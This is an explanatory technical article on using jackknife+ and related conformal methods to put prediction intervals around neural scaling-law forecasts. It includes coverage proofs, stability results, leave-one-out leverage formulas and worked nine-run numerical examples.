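# Jackknife+ prediction intervals for extrapolating neural scaling laws

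## What is a scaling-law forecast, and why is there often no run to test it on?

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers train a series of small models (the pilot runs), fit the formula to their results, and use it to predict how a much larger model (the target run) will perform before paying to train it. The forecast is a single number, and anyone about to commit a large budget based on it will want to know how far off it may be. The jackknife+, a statistical method, puts a range around a prediction by refitting the formula with one data point left out at a time.

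Developers usually forecast the loss. For a language model, this is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that actually came next in some text. A lower loss is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²² operations.

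### The power law and its straight line

The usual formula linking the two is a power law with a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, uses this form of the law. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute is used. A sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. For language, E corresponds to the entropy of natural text, since even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. Microsoft AI fits the law to a ladder of smaller models, each trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter, and then often inverts it to find how much compute the old design would have needed to match a new design's loss. Dividing that by the compute the new design used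 gives the new design's efficiency gain.

Exponents tend to be small. In one of their fits, Bu and colleagues found a = 0.091, which means that ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the loss above the floor. Halving that excess takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, here roughly 2,000 times. People extrapolate so far because worthwhile improvements take orders of magnitude more compute than the runs they have the budget to repeat.

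Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − a·log C,

a straight line in log C with slope −a. If E is known, or is zero, the fit is an ordinary linear regression with two unknowns. If E is unknown, the left-hand side contains a quantity that the fit has to find, every trial value of E moves all the points, and the problem stops being linear. Part of it stays easy. For any fixed exponent the original formula is linear in E and A, so, as Bu and colleagues point out, least squares gives both in closed form and only a one-dimensional search over the exponent remains. One can also ignore the floor and draw the line through log L itself, but *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) warns that a straight line is a fair approximation only far above the floor.

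### How researchers fit the law

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers, of which 45 used a power law to quantify the trend and 23 did not describe how they optimised the fit. The papers that reported their number of data points used between 4 and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

The most common recipe for fitting a scaling law comes from the 2022 work of Hoffmann and colleagues on the language model Chinchilla. Their formula has one power-law term for model size and another for amount of data, with five parameters to fit in all. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe the recipe in detail in *Ambiguous Fits*. It minimises the Huber loss of the differences between log predicted loss and log observed loss. The Huber loss grows with the square of a small difference but only in proportion to a large one, which limits the effect of one bad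 run on the fitted curve. The switch from square to proportional growth is usually set at a difference of 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss. The problem is non-convex, so an optimiser can settle on a false minimum. The original recipe therefore starts a local optimiser from each of 4,500 grid points and keeps the best result. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use the same objective with random starting points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses plain least squares for formulas with a closed-form solution and Huber fits for the harder ones.

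A close fit to the pilot runs is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic data set on which two curves came within 1% of the best possible fitting loss. At 300 times the training range, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real data sets, they searched for curves that matched the pilot runs at least as well as the standard fit did, and the estimated compute for a target loss varied across these curves by factors between 14 and 146.

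Forecasts can still be very accurate. The Marin project, an open model-building effort, trained a family of models called Delphi and registered its forecast for the largest one in advance. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the 2026 model card of a smaller member of the family, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³-FLOP run and used 300 times less compute than that run. *Meta Models* (2026), a later analysis of the same family, shows how much the accuracy depended on the fit. It used 81 runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict seven larger ones. A Chinchilla-type law fitted to the 81 runs missed by 0.149 nats on average, about eight times the average miss of the Marin team's own forecast. Measuring this difference required the seven larger runs, which a developer does not have when deciding whether to pay for a target run.

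### What an interval promises

Suppose a commuter has timed nine bus trips to work and they averaged 31 minutes. A range for the route's true average, say 29 to 33 minutes, is a confidence interval, and its width shrinks towards zero as she times more trips. A range for tomorrow's trip is a prediction interval. It has to allow for tomorrow's traffic as well as her uncertainty about the average, so it stays wide however many trips she times.

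The final loss of a training run also varies by chance. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds, and so different starting weights or data order, end at slightly different losses. A confidence band around the fitted curve leaves out this variation. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, drew such bands by bootstrap, resampling their data points 1,000 times, fitting a line each time, and taking the middle 95% of the lines. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw a 90% confidence band around an extrapolated fit, which is for the mean of the log excess loss and takes the floor as known. A developer who reads either band as a range for the target run's loss will expect too much precision.

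A prediction interval is judged by its coverage, the probability that it contains the new observation. The usual goal is coverage of at least 1 − α, which is 90% when α = 0.1. This probability describes the whole procedure rather than any single interval. If one repeated the pilot runs, the fit and the target run together many times, the resulting intervals should contain the target run's result in at least 90% of the repetitions.

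The commuter can get 90% coverage by predicting that tomorrow's trip will be no longer than the longest of her nine trips so far. If nothing about the route is changing, every ordering of the ten travel times, including tomorrow's, is equally likely. Tomorrow's trip then has a one in ten chance of being the longest, so her prediction holds with probability 90%, whatever the distribution of travel times. Ties can only raise this probability.

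She relied on exchangeability, which means that reordering the data points, including the new one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though they are not independent, since an ace dealt now makes a later ace less likely. A child's heights on successive birthdays are not exchangeable because the latest is always the largest, so the commuter's rule would fail every year.

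### The hold-out method and its rank rule

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turns the commuter's argument into intervals for any prediction formula. Its simplest member is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present with half of the data for fitting and half for testing. For a scaling law it would go as follows. Fit the law to some of the pilot runs. Use it to predict the m runs held out, and record the absolute error of each prediction. Sort these errors and take the one with rank

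k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the forecast for the new run plus or minus that error. If the nine held-out errors in log loss go up to 0.012, say, and the forecast loss is 2.00, the 90% interval runs from about 1.976 to 2.024.

The rule is based on the ranks of the errors. If the new run's error is exchangeable with the m held-out errors, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the order, so it is no larger than the k-th smallest held-out error with probability at least k/(m + 1). The rule picks the smallest k for which k/(m + 1) is at least 1 − α. This argument doesn't require the fitted law to be right, because a law that predicts poorly has large held-out errors and therefore gets a wide interval.

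But if k exceeds m, no error has the required rank, and the only interval with the promised coverage is infinitely wide. A finite interval requires m to be at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 held-out runs for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With one held-out run, a finite interval can guarantee at most 50% coverage.

These numbers are hard to meet with training runs. Bu and colleagues fitted their law to models between 1.18 and 4.16 billion parameters and predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. That accuracy is impressive, but by the rank rule a single check supports only a 50% interval. The seven large Delphi runs, an unusually large test set, would support an 87.5% interval. Both figures assume that the errors on the held-out runs are exchangeable with the error on the next target, which is doubtful when that target is larger than all of those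 runs.

### What a hold-out run costs

In a modest series of nine pilot runs, each might use 10^0.25 ≈ 1.78 times the compute of the one before, so that the largest uses 100 times as much as the smallest. The largest run would then account for about 44% of all the compute, and the two largest together for 69%.

The largest run is also the one people most want to hold out for testing. Bryant and Liu test their formulas on roughly the top tenth of runs by compute, because the purpose of a scaling law is to predict large runs from small ones. That makes sense for comparing formulas on existing data, but a developer with nine runs and a decision to make would have to fit the law without the run that used nearly half the budget.

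Setting the largest run aside also makes the fit less precise. When E is known, the law is a straight line. If the runs scatter equally around it, the variance of the fitted slope is σ²/S, where σ² is the variance of a single run about the line and S is the sum of squared distances of the runs from their average position on the log-compute axis. Measured in steps of a quarter of a factor of ten, S is 60 for all nine runs and 42 for the first eight, so leaving out the largest run raises the variance of the slope by about 43%. The variance of the line's height at a target ten times beyond the ninth run rises more, by about 57%, because the target is also farther from the average position of the remaining runs.

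Testing on a run that used less compute is possible, but it is a weaker test of the forecast. The middle run of the nine used 4% of the compute and is exactly at the average position on the horizontal axis, so removing it doesn't change the slope's variance. The error on that run shows how well the line interpolates between neighbouring runs, which was already in little doubt.

This provides only one held-out run, but a 90% interval needs nine. Holding out nine of the existing runs would leave none to fit the scaling law to. Repeating the largest pilot run nine times would take about four times as much compute as the whole original series, and nine runs at the target scale would make the forecast pointless. Ivgi and colleagues, working with far smaller models, noted that the extra runs needed to estimate uncertainty use up part of the compute that scaling laws are supposed to save.

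A developer could hold out the largest run, measure the forecast's error on it, and then refit the law to all nine runs. The final forecast would use every result, but the measured error would be for the eight-run fit, and the split conformal guarantee would not carry over to the nine-run fit. Still, the two fits are closely related, and any of the nine runs could have been the one left out. Refitting a curve takes very little compute compared with training a model, so a developer can leave out each run in turn and collect nine errors, while still using all nine runs in the final fit. The question is whether errors from these refits can replace errors from held-out runs.

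## How do the jackknife and jackknife+ make a prediction interval?

The distances of the pilot runs from the fitted curve, called in-sample residuals, understate how wrong a scaling-law forecast might be, because the curve was chosen to make them small. Suppose a straight line is fitted by least squares to nine runs that scatter independently around the true line with variance σ². The squared residuals are then 7/9 of σ² on average, because the line's two coefficients fit part of the noise. A linear formula with five coefficients would lower the average to 4/9 of σ², and one with nine would pass through every run. A new run scatters around the true line with the full variance σ², and the error in the fitted line adds to its expected squared distance from that line. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, call an interval built from in-sample residuals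 "naive" and expect it to miss too often in ordinary use.

Leaving a run out of the fit removes this bias. Number the pilot runs from 1 to n, and write xᵢ for the log compute of run i and yᵢ for its result, such as the log of its loss above the floor. Let f be the law fitted to all n runs and f₋ᵢ the law fitted to all of them except run i. The leave-one-out residual of run i is

Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|.

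Run i had no influence on f₋ᵢ, so Rᵢ is a genuine prediction error, though for a law fitted to n − 1 runs instead of n.

### Three intervals from the same residuals

The jackknife interval reuses the rank from the hold-out method, k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, now counted over all n runs. If x₀ is the log compute of the target run, the interval is

f(x₀) ± the k-th smallest of R₁, …, Rₙ.

The jackknife interval is centred on the forecast of the law fitted to all n runs, but its width comes from residuals that measure how well laws fitted to n − 1 runs predict. If adding or removing one run would move the forecast a lot, the width doesn't reflect that.

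Barber and colleagues introduced the jackknife+ to fix this. It pairs each leave-one-out law's own forecast at the target, f₋ᵢ(x₀), with that law's residual:

lower end = the k-th largest of the n values f₋ᵢ(x₀) − Rᵢ

upper end = the k-th smallest of the n values f₋ᵢ(x₀) + Rᵢ

If all the leave-one-out forecasts equal f(x₀), this is the jackknife interval again. If k exceeds n, both methods give an infinite interval.

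An invented example shows how the two methods differ. It uses the nine runs from the previous section and a target with ten times the compute of the largest run. The law is a straight line in the log of the excess loss. Entries below are in thousandths of a log unit, so 10 means about 1% of the excess loss. The last three columns are relative to the full fit's forecast.

| Run | Error in the full fit | Leave-one-out error | Forecast without this run | Forecast minus residual | Forecast plus residual |
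|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | +4.8 | +2.0 | −2.8 | +6.9 |
| 2 | −5.0 | −6.8 | −2.0 | −8.7 | +4.8 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| 4 | +4.0 | +4.6 | +0.1 | −4.5 | +4.7 |
| 5 | −4.0 | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4.0 | +5.0 |
| 6 | +2.0 | +2.3 | −0.6 | −2.9 | +1.7 |
| 7 | −6.0 | −7.3 | +2.8 | −4.5 | +10.1 |
| 8 | +7.0 | +9.5 | −4.8 | −14.3 | +4.6 |
| 9 | −2.0 | −3.2 | +2.1 | −1.1 | +5.3 |

With nine runs and α = 0.1, k is 9, so only the most extreme values determine the intervals. The naive interval is ±7.0 and the jackknife interval is ±9.5. The jackknife+ interval runs from −14.3 to +10.1, so it is 29% wider than the jackknife interval and extends further down than up. Run 8 sets the lower end. It lies well above the line, so the law fitted without it misses it by 9.5 and also gives a lower forecast for the target. Both effects push the lower end down.

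Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for α up to 0.5, the jackknife+ interval always contains the median of the leave-one-out forecasts. In the example, that median is 0.2 above the full fit's forecast. The interval isn't centred on the full fit's forecast and in extreme cases doesn't contain it.

A more cautious variant, the jackknife-minmax, combines the most extreme leave-one-out forecasts with the k-th smallest residual, whichever runs they come from:

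from min f₋ᵢ(x₀) − R₍ₖ₎ to max f₋ᵢ(x₀) + R₍ₖ₎,

where R₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest residual. In the example it runs from −14.3 to +12.2. It always contains the jackknife+ interval.

CV+ works like the jackknife+ but splits the runs into K groups and leaves out one group at a time. Each run's residual and forecast come from the law fitted without that run's group. CV+ needs fewer refits, but its guarantee is weaker when n is small. For nine runs in three groups of three and α = 0.1, the coverage bound that Barber and colleagues prove is only 63%.

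All of these intervals treat errors above and below the forecast alike. For skewed errors, Barber and colleagues give a version with signed residuals that divides α between the two ends and keeps the same guarantees. If α = 0.1 is split evenly, each end gets 0.05, and both ends are finite only with at least 19 runs.

### What the three intervals guarantee

Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ interval contains the target's result with probability at least 1 − 2α, and the jackknife-minmax interval with probability at least 1 − α. Both results hold for any n of at least 2 and any distribution of the data, even if the fitted law is wrong. They assume that the n runs and the target are exchangeable and that the fitting method is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same law regardless of the order of the points.

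The symmetry requirement is easy to meet. Least squares meets it, and so does the Huber fit started from a fixed grid. Random starting points are also fine. Bian and Barber (2022) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that a randomised method qualifies as long as its random choices treat all the points alike. A script that gave extra weight to whichever run finished last would not qualify.

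The jackknife has no such guarantee, and its coverage can be zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a fitting method that predicts 0 everywhere if the number of data points is even and 1 if it is odd, whatever their values. Suppose every outcome is 0 and there are nine data points. Each leave-one-out fit uses eight points and correctly predicts 0, so all nine residuals are zero. The full fit uses nine points and predicts 1. The jackknife interval is therefore the single value 1, which never contains the true outcome.

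Nobody would fit a scaling law this way, but a milder version could happen. Suppose a script adds a floor term to the law only once it has nine runs. With exactly nine runs, it would include the floor term in the forecast but leave it out of the fits behind all the residuals, since each of those uses only eight runs.

The jackknife+ gets the even-odd example right. All its centres come from eight-point fits, so its interval is the single value 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why the method works in general. The jackknife uses Rᵢ, an error of a law fitted to n − 1 points, to estimate the error of a law fitted to all n points, but the two errors can have different distributions. The jackknife+ in effect compares Rᵢ with |y₀ − f₋ᵢ(x₀)|, where y₀ is the target's result. Both are errors of the same law, f₋ᵢ, on points it was not fitted to.

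### The proof, and where it needs exchangeability

The proof by Barber and colleagues starts by adding the target and its true result to the data, as if its run had finished, which makes n + 1 points. For every pair of points i and j, we fit the law to the other n − 1 points and use it to predict both. We say that i beats j if the error at i is larger than the error at j. When the pair is run i and the target, the fitted law is f₋ᵢ. So the target beats run i exactly when |y₀ − f₋ᵢ(x₀)| > Rᵢ, which means that y₀ lies outside f₋ᵢ(x₀) ± Rᵢ.

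If the jackknife+ interval misses y₀, then y₀ lies above at least k of the values f₋ᵢ(x₀) + Rᵢ or below at least k of the values f₋ᵢ(x₀) − Rᵢ. In both cases, the target beats at least k runs. Barber and colleagues call a point "strange" if it beats at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the others, so the interval can miss only if the target is strange.

The next step is to count how many strange points there can be. Each point meets n others, so a strange point fails to beat at most α(n + 1) − 1 of them. If there are s strange points, they form s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and in every pair at least one point fails to beat the other. Hence

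s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s·(α(n + 1) − 1), which gives s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1.

This is pure counting and holds for any data whatsoever.

Only the last step uses exchangeability. If the target is exchangeable with the pilot runs and the fitting method is symmetric, each of the n + 1 points has the same probability of being strange. That probability is the expected number of strange points divided by n + 1, which is less than 2α, so the interval misses the target with probability below 2α.

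Even without exchangeability, fewer than 2α(n + 1) of the points are strange, but the target could be one of them every time. This is an obvious risk when the target run uses more compute than every pilot run.

The factor of 2 arises because each pair of points is compared using a different fit. If a single fit supplied all n + 1 errors, they would form one ranking, and at most a share α of the points could beat a share 1 − α of the others. Full conformal prediction guarantees 1 − α coverage this way, but it has to refit the law for every candidate value of the target's result. When each pair has its own fit, the comparisons can go in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case with ten points and α = 0.4, where a point is strange if it beats at least six others. Seven of the points each beat three of the other six in a circle, and each also beats all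 three remaining points. All seven are therefore strange, whereas a single ranking would allow only four strange points.

Circles this bad seem to be rare. Barber and colleagues constructed a distribution and a fitting method for which the jackknife+ has coverage of only about 1 − 2α, so the theorem needs the factor of 2. But their upper bound on the coverage in that example is 1 − 2α + 6√(ln n / n), which for α = 0.1 drops below 90% only at around 38,000 data points. In their experiments, the jackknife+ had coverage close to 1 − α.

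### Stability

The usual explanation for coverage near 1 − α is stability: adding or removing one data point barely changes the prediction. Barber and colleagues make this precise with two numbers. A fitting method is stable with tolerance ε and failure rate ν if

P(|f(x₀) − f₋ᵢ(x₀)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ν.

The jackknife interval, widened by ε at each end, provably contains the new result with probability at least 1 − α − 2√ν. For the jackknife+ interval, widened by 2ε at each end, the bound is 1 − α − 4√ν. If results vary continuously, widening an interval slightly adds little probability, so the original intervals contain the new result nearly as often.

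If the target's result were available, we could predict each run from all the other runs plus the target. The n errors from these ideal fits and the full fit's error at the target would be exchangeable, because each comes from predicting one of n + 1 points from the other n. The k-th smallest of the n errors would therefore give an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α. The jackknife's real leave-one-out fits lack the target, but for a stable method, adding one point changes the prediction by more than ε in only a share ν of cases. Most of the real residuals are therefore within ε of the ideal ones.

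For nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the outcomes of the K data points closest to the new one, ε and ν are easy to find. Removing a point changes the prediction only if that point is among the K, so the method is stable with ε = 0 and ν = K/n, whatever the data. With K = 1 and n = 100, the jackknife's coverage bound is still 20 percentage points below 1 − α, and the jackknife+'s is 40 points below. For a series of nine or twenty training runs, the theorem therefore helps explain why the intervals tend to work but can't guarantee that they will.

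*Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (Amann, Leeb and Steinberger, 2025) shows that the jackknife and the jackknife+ become equivalent as n grows if the fitting method is stable, and that the jackknife essentially requires stability. A user has to take stability partly on trust, because no test can reliably certify it without assumptions about the data and the method. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) cites a proof that no such test exists, and mentions ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) as one of the few methods that are stable by construction.

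The stability of a scaling-law fit depends heavily on where the target is. In the invented example, leaving out run 8 moved the forecast by half of that run's leave-one-out error, while leaving out run 5, in the middle, moved it by only a ninth of run 5's error. The larger runs have more influence when the target is farther away, so a fit can be stable between the pilot runs but unstable at a hundred times their compute.

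### Least squares with too many coefficients

Barber and colleagues ran a simulation to test how instability affects each interval. They used n = 100 data points, a coverage target of 90%, and between 5 and 200 input variables. The inputs were independent standard normal variables, and each outcome was a linear combination of them plus normal noise with variance 1. They fitted the model by least squares. When there were more coefficients than data points, many solutions fitted perfectly, and they chose the one with the smallest coefficients. For each number of variables, they ran 50 trials, each with new data and 100 test points.

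With far fewer variables than data points, the jackknife and the jackknife+ both covered about 90% of the new points and had nearly the same width. At 100 variables, where the 100 data points are only just enough to determine the coefficients, the jackknife's coverage fell to around 50%, while the jackknife+ stayed at 90% with an interval only slightly wider. Well beyond 100 variables, the fit became stable again, so the two methods agreed. The jackknife-minmax covered more than 90% throughout. The naive interval got steadily worse, and from 100 variables on it had zero width and zero coverage because the fit passed through every data point.

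They also tried ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on three real data sets, with 200 training points each time. The jackknife and jackknife+ intervals both had coverage very close to 90%, and the jackknife+ intervals were slightly wider where the regression method was less stable. Hold-out intervals, which used half the points for fitting, were sometimes much wider.

A straight line fitted to nine runs is far from the unstable case, because each refit estimates two coefficients from eight runs. Other scaling-law fits are closer to it. A power law with an unknown floor has three parameters, and Li and colleagues' survey included papers with as few as four data points. Leaving out one of four runs leaves three runs to determine three parameters, and a forecast from such a fit can take almost any value. The extra width of the jackknife+ interval is then the main protection,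 but the interval may well be too wide to be useful.

### What the guarantee is worth with few runs

To guarantee 90% coverage with the 1 − 2α theorem, we must set α = 0.05. The rank rule then requires at least 19 runs for a finite interval. Few developers have that many pilot runs they would treat as comparable.

The counting step in the proof gives a slightly stronger guarantee than the theorem, and the difference matters for short series. With nine runs and α = 0.1, a strange point has to beat all nine others. Only one of the ten points can do that, so the probability that the target is strange is at most 1/10. The jackknife+ interval from nine exchangeable runs therefore has guaranteed coverage of 90%, compared with the theorem's 80%. This interval runs from the lowest of the nine lower values to the highest of the nine upper ones. By the same reasoning, 19 runs guarantee 95% at α = 0.05.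 At α = 0.1, 19 runs allow up to three strange points out of twenty, so the guarantee is 85%. To guarantee 90%, the hold-out method needs nine runs in addition to those used for fitting.

Another limitation is that the guarantee, like any statement of coverage, is an average over repetitions, and a developer has only one data set. Suppose the travel times of the commuter from the previous section are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and she uses the longest of nine trips as her limit. If those nine trips happened to be quick, her limit will be too low from then on. The probability that a share c or less of her later trips will stay within the limit is c⁹. The average share is 90%, but for one in ten commuters who use this rule, it is below 77%.

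Bian and Barber prove that, for any distribution with continuously varying inputs, some symmetric fitting method makes the jackknife+ interval miss almost every new outcome on about a fraction α of data sets and contain almost every one on the rest. Their example method gives each input a position on a clock face and adds the positions of the points it was fitted to and the point it has to predict. Depending on where the sum falls, it predicts either zero or a value far beyond any realistic outcome. On the data sets where the interval fails, all the leave-one-out predictions are zero, so the residuals look normal, but most predictions for new points are the unrealistic value.

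This method is contrived too, but Bian and Barber also saw poor coverage on individual data sets when they simulated ordinary linear regression with about as many coefficients as data points. CV+ avoids the problem if each group is large, because the residuals within a group come from one fit and are independent given that fit. Groups of two or three training runs are much too small for this.

Liang and Barber also prove that if adding many more points would barely change the predictions, the jackknife+ covers at a rate close to 1 − α on most individual data sets. But their bound needs a lot of data. It may fail on about 3δ of data sets even for a perfectly stable method, and one of its terms is 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs. With δ = 0.1 and nine runs, this term alone exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing the term down to 0.05 takes about 4,100 runs.

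The width of the interval also varies from one data set to the next. *PRESCCO* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prediction intervals for patients with neurodegenerative diseases, notes this about conformal methods in general. The width depends on the largest few residuals, so there are few data points to estimate it from. With nine runs and α = 0.1, each end of the jackknife+ interval comes from a single run (runs 7 and 8 in the example). Repeating the series with new random seeds could give a noticeably narrower or wider interval for the same target.

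## How does one linear fit give every leave-one-out residual?

If the scaling law is a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, the fit to all nine pilot runs is enough to calculate what nine refits, each without one of the runs, would give. A run's leave-one-out residual is its ordinary residual divided by one minus its leverage, a number that depends only on how much compute the runs used. A similar number gives the forecast that the line would make for the target if it were fitted without that run. The jackknife+ needs only these residuals and forecasts, which also explain why its interval widens with distance while the jackknife's doesn't.

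### Removing one run from the fit

Least squares starts from a matrix X with one row per run. For a straight line, the row for run i is zᵢᵀ = (1, xᵢ), where xᵢ is the run's log compute and the 1 is for the intercept. The fitted coefficients are

b = M⁻¹Xᵀy, where M = XᵀX,

and the forecast at the target is f(x₀) = z₀ᵀb. The fitted values at the pilot runs are Hy, where H = XM⁻¹Xᵀ is the hat matrix. Its entry hᵢⱼ = zᵢᵀM⁻¹zⱼ is the weight of run j's result in the fitted value for run i. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the leverage of run i: if that run's result had come out higher by 1, the line at that point would be higher by hᵢᵢ.

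M is the sum of the terms zᵢzᵢᵀ over all runs, so leaving out run i subtracts one term. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse after such a subtraction:

(M − zᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ + M⁻¹zᵢzᵢᵀM⁻¹/(1 − hᵢᵢ).

We can check this formula by multiplying its right-hand side by M − zᵢzᵢᵀ. The result is the identity matrix plus a multiple of zᵢzᵢᵀM⁻¹. The multiplier is 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ) − 1 − hᵢᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ), which is zero.

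Leaving out run i also turns Xᵀy into Xᵀy − zᵢyᵢ. Multiplying this by the new inverse gives the coefficients of the line without run i:

b₋ᵢ = b − M⁻¹zᵢyᵢ + M⁻¹zᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − hᵢᵢyᵢ)/(1 − hᵢᵢ).

The last two terms share the factor M⁻¹zᵢ. Put them over the common denominator and write eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for the ordinary residual. Then

b₋ᵢ = b − M⁻¹zᵢ·eᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ).

At run i itself, the new line therefore predicts f(xᵢ) − hᵢᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ). Subtracting this from yᵢ gives the leave-one-out residual, now with its sign:

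rᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ).

At the target, the same line predicts

f₋ᵢ(x₀) = f(x₀) − h₀ᵢrᵢ, where h₀ᵢ = z₀ᵀM⁻¹zᵢ.

Both results are exact. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) uses them to build jackknife+ intervals for polynomials that approximate computationally demanding simulations. As in scaling-law fitting, each data point takes a lot of computation, and there are few of them.

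A shorter argument shows why the formulas hold. Adding a ninth run that lies exactly on the line fitted to the other eight doesn't move the line, because it already fits the new point perfectly. So f₋ᵢ is also the line that all nine runs would give if the result of run i were lower by rᵢ. A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the results, with weight h₀ᵢ on run i, so this change lowers the forecast by h₀ᵢrᵢ. It lowers the line at run i by hᵢᵢrᵢ, so rᵢ = eᵢ + hᵢᵢrᵢ. Solving for rᵢ gives the formula again. Jun and Ohn (2025) prove the target formula this way in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*. The argument relies on a property they call self-stability, which also holds for some methods other than least squares.

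### Leverage along the compute axis

For a straight line, both weights have simple forms. If we measure log compute from its mean x̄, the matrix M becomes diagonal, with entries n and S, where S is again the sum of squared distances of the runs from x̄. Hence

hᵢᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/S

h₀ᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/S.

The 1/n term in each leverage comes from the intercept. A program that centres its data first may leave this term out of the leverages it reports, which is why *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) divides by 1 − hᵢ − 1/n instead of 1 − hᵢ.

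The leverages add up to the number of fitted coefficients, so a straight line fitted to nine runs has an average leverage of 2/9. The spacing of the runs determines how evenly the leverage is distributed. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) examines what this means for planning a study before any outcomes are available. If the results scatter around the true line with variance σ², the expected squared leave-one-out error of run i is σ²/(1 − hᵢᵢ). This grows increasingly fast as the leverage approaches 1, so uneven leverage raises the average squared error.

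In a series of nine evenly spaced runs, the largest has a leverage of 0.38. Suppose a developer instead trains eight runs, each with about 1.8 times the compute of the one before, and then a ninth with 100 times the compute of the eighth. The ninth run has a leverage of 0.77, and its leave-one-out residual is 4.3 times its ordinary residual. Leverage that high forces the fitted line close to the run, so a small ordinary residual there is weak evidence that the law holds.

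If eight runs use the same compute and the ninth uses more, the fitted line passes exactly through the ninth. That run's leverage is 1 and its residual is 0, so the formula gives 0/0. No leave-one-out residual exists for the ninth run, because the other eight do not determine a slope. With more coefficients than runs, the formula generally gives 0/0 at every point. The leave-one-out residuals still exist for the smallest-coefficient solution in Barber and colleagues' simulation, and *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) gives a separate shortcut for them.

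### Nine runs worked through

Suppose nine runs use between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, each 1.78 times as much as the one before. The irreducible loss is zero, and the least-squares line is

log₁₀L = log₁₀3 − 0.05(log₁₀C − 19).

The fitted loss is 3 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and falls by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. Residuals and forecasts are in thousandths of a base-10 log unit, so 1 means about 0.23% of the loss. If u is the number of steps from the middle run, with each step multiplying compute by 10^0.25, the runs lie at u = −4, …, 4 and S is 60.

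Run 8, at u = 3, has leverage 1/9 + 9/60 = 0.261, so its ordinary residual of −3 becomes a leave-one-out residual of −3/(1 − 0.261) = −4.06. For a target at 10²² FLOPs, where u = 12, run 8 has weight 1/9 + 12·3/60 = 0.711 in the forecast. Removing it would therefore raise the forecast by 0.711 × 4.06 = 2.89. An increase makes sense because run 8 lies below the fitted line and pulls it down.

The last three columns are relative to the full fit's forecast at 10²².

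| Run | log₁₀C | Ordinary residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Weight in the forecast at 10²² | Forecast without this run | Forecast minus absolute residual | Forecast plus absolute residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.00 | +2 | 0.378 | +3.21 | −0.69 | +2.21 | −1.00 | +5.43 |
| 2 | 18.25 | −3 | 0.261 | −4.06 | −0.49 | −1.98 | −6.05 | +2.08 |
| 3 | 18.50 | +1 | 0.178 | +1.22 | −0.29 | +0.35 | −0.86 | +1.57 |
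| 4 | 18.75 | −2 | 0.128 | −2.29 | −0.09 | −0.20 | −2.50 | +2.09 |
| 5 | 19.00 | +2 | 0.111 | +2.25 | +0.11 | −0.25 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| 6 | 19.25 | +2 | 0.128 | +2.29 | +0.31 | −0.71 | −3.01 | +1.58 |
| 7 | 19.50 | −1 | 0.178 | −1.22 | +0.51 | +0.62 | −0.59 | +1.84 |
| 8 | 19.75 | −3 | 0.261 | −4.06 | +0.71 | +2.89 | −1.17 | +6.95 |
| 9 | 20.00 | +2 | 0.378 | +3.21 | +0.91 | −2.93 | −6.14 | +0.29 |

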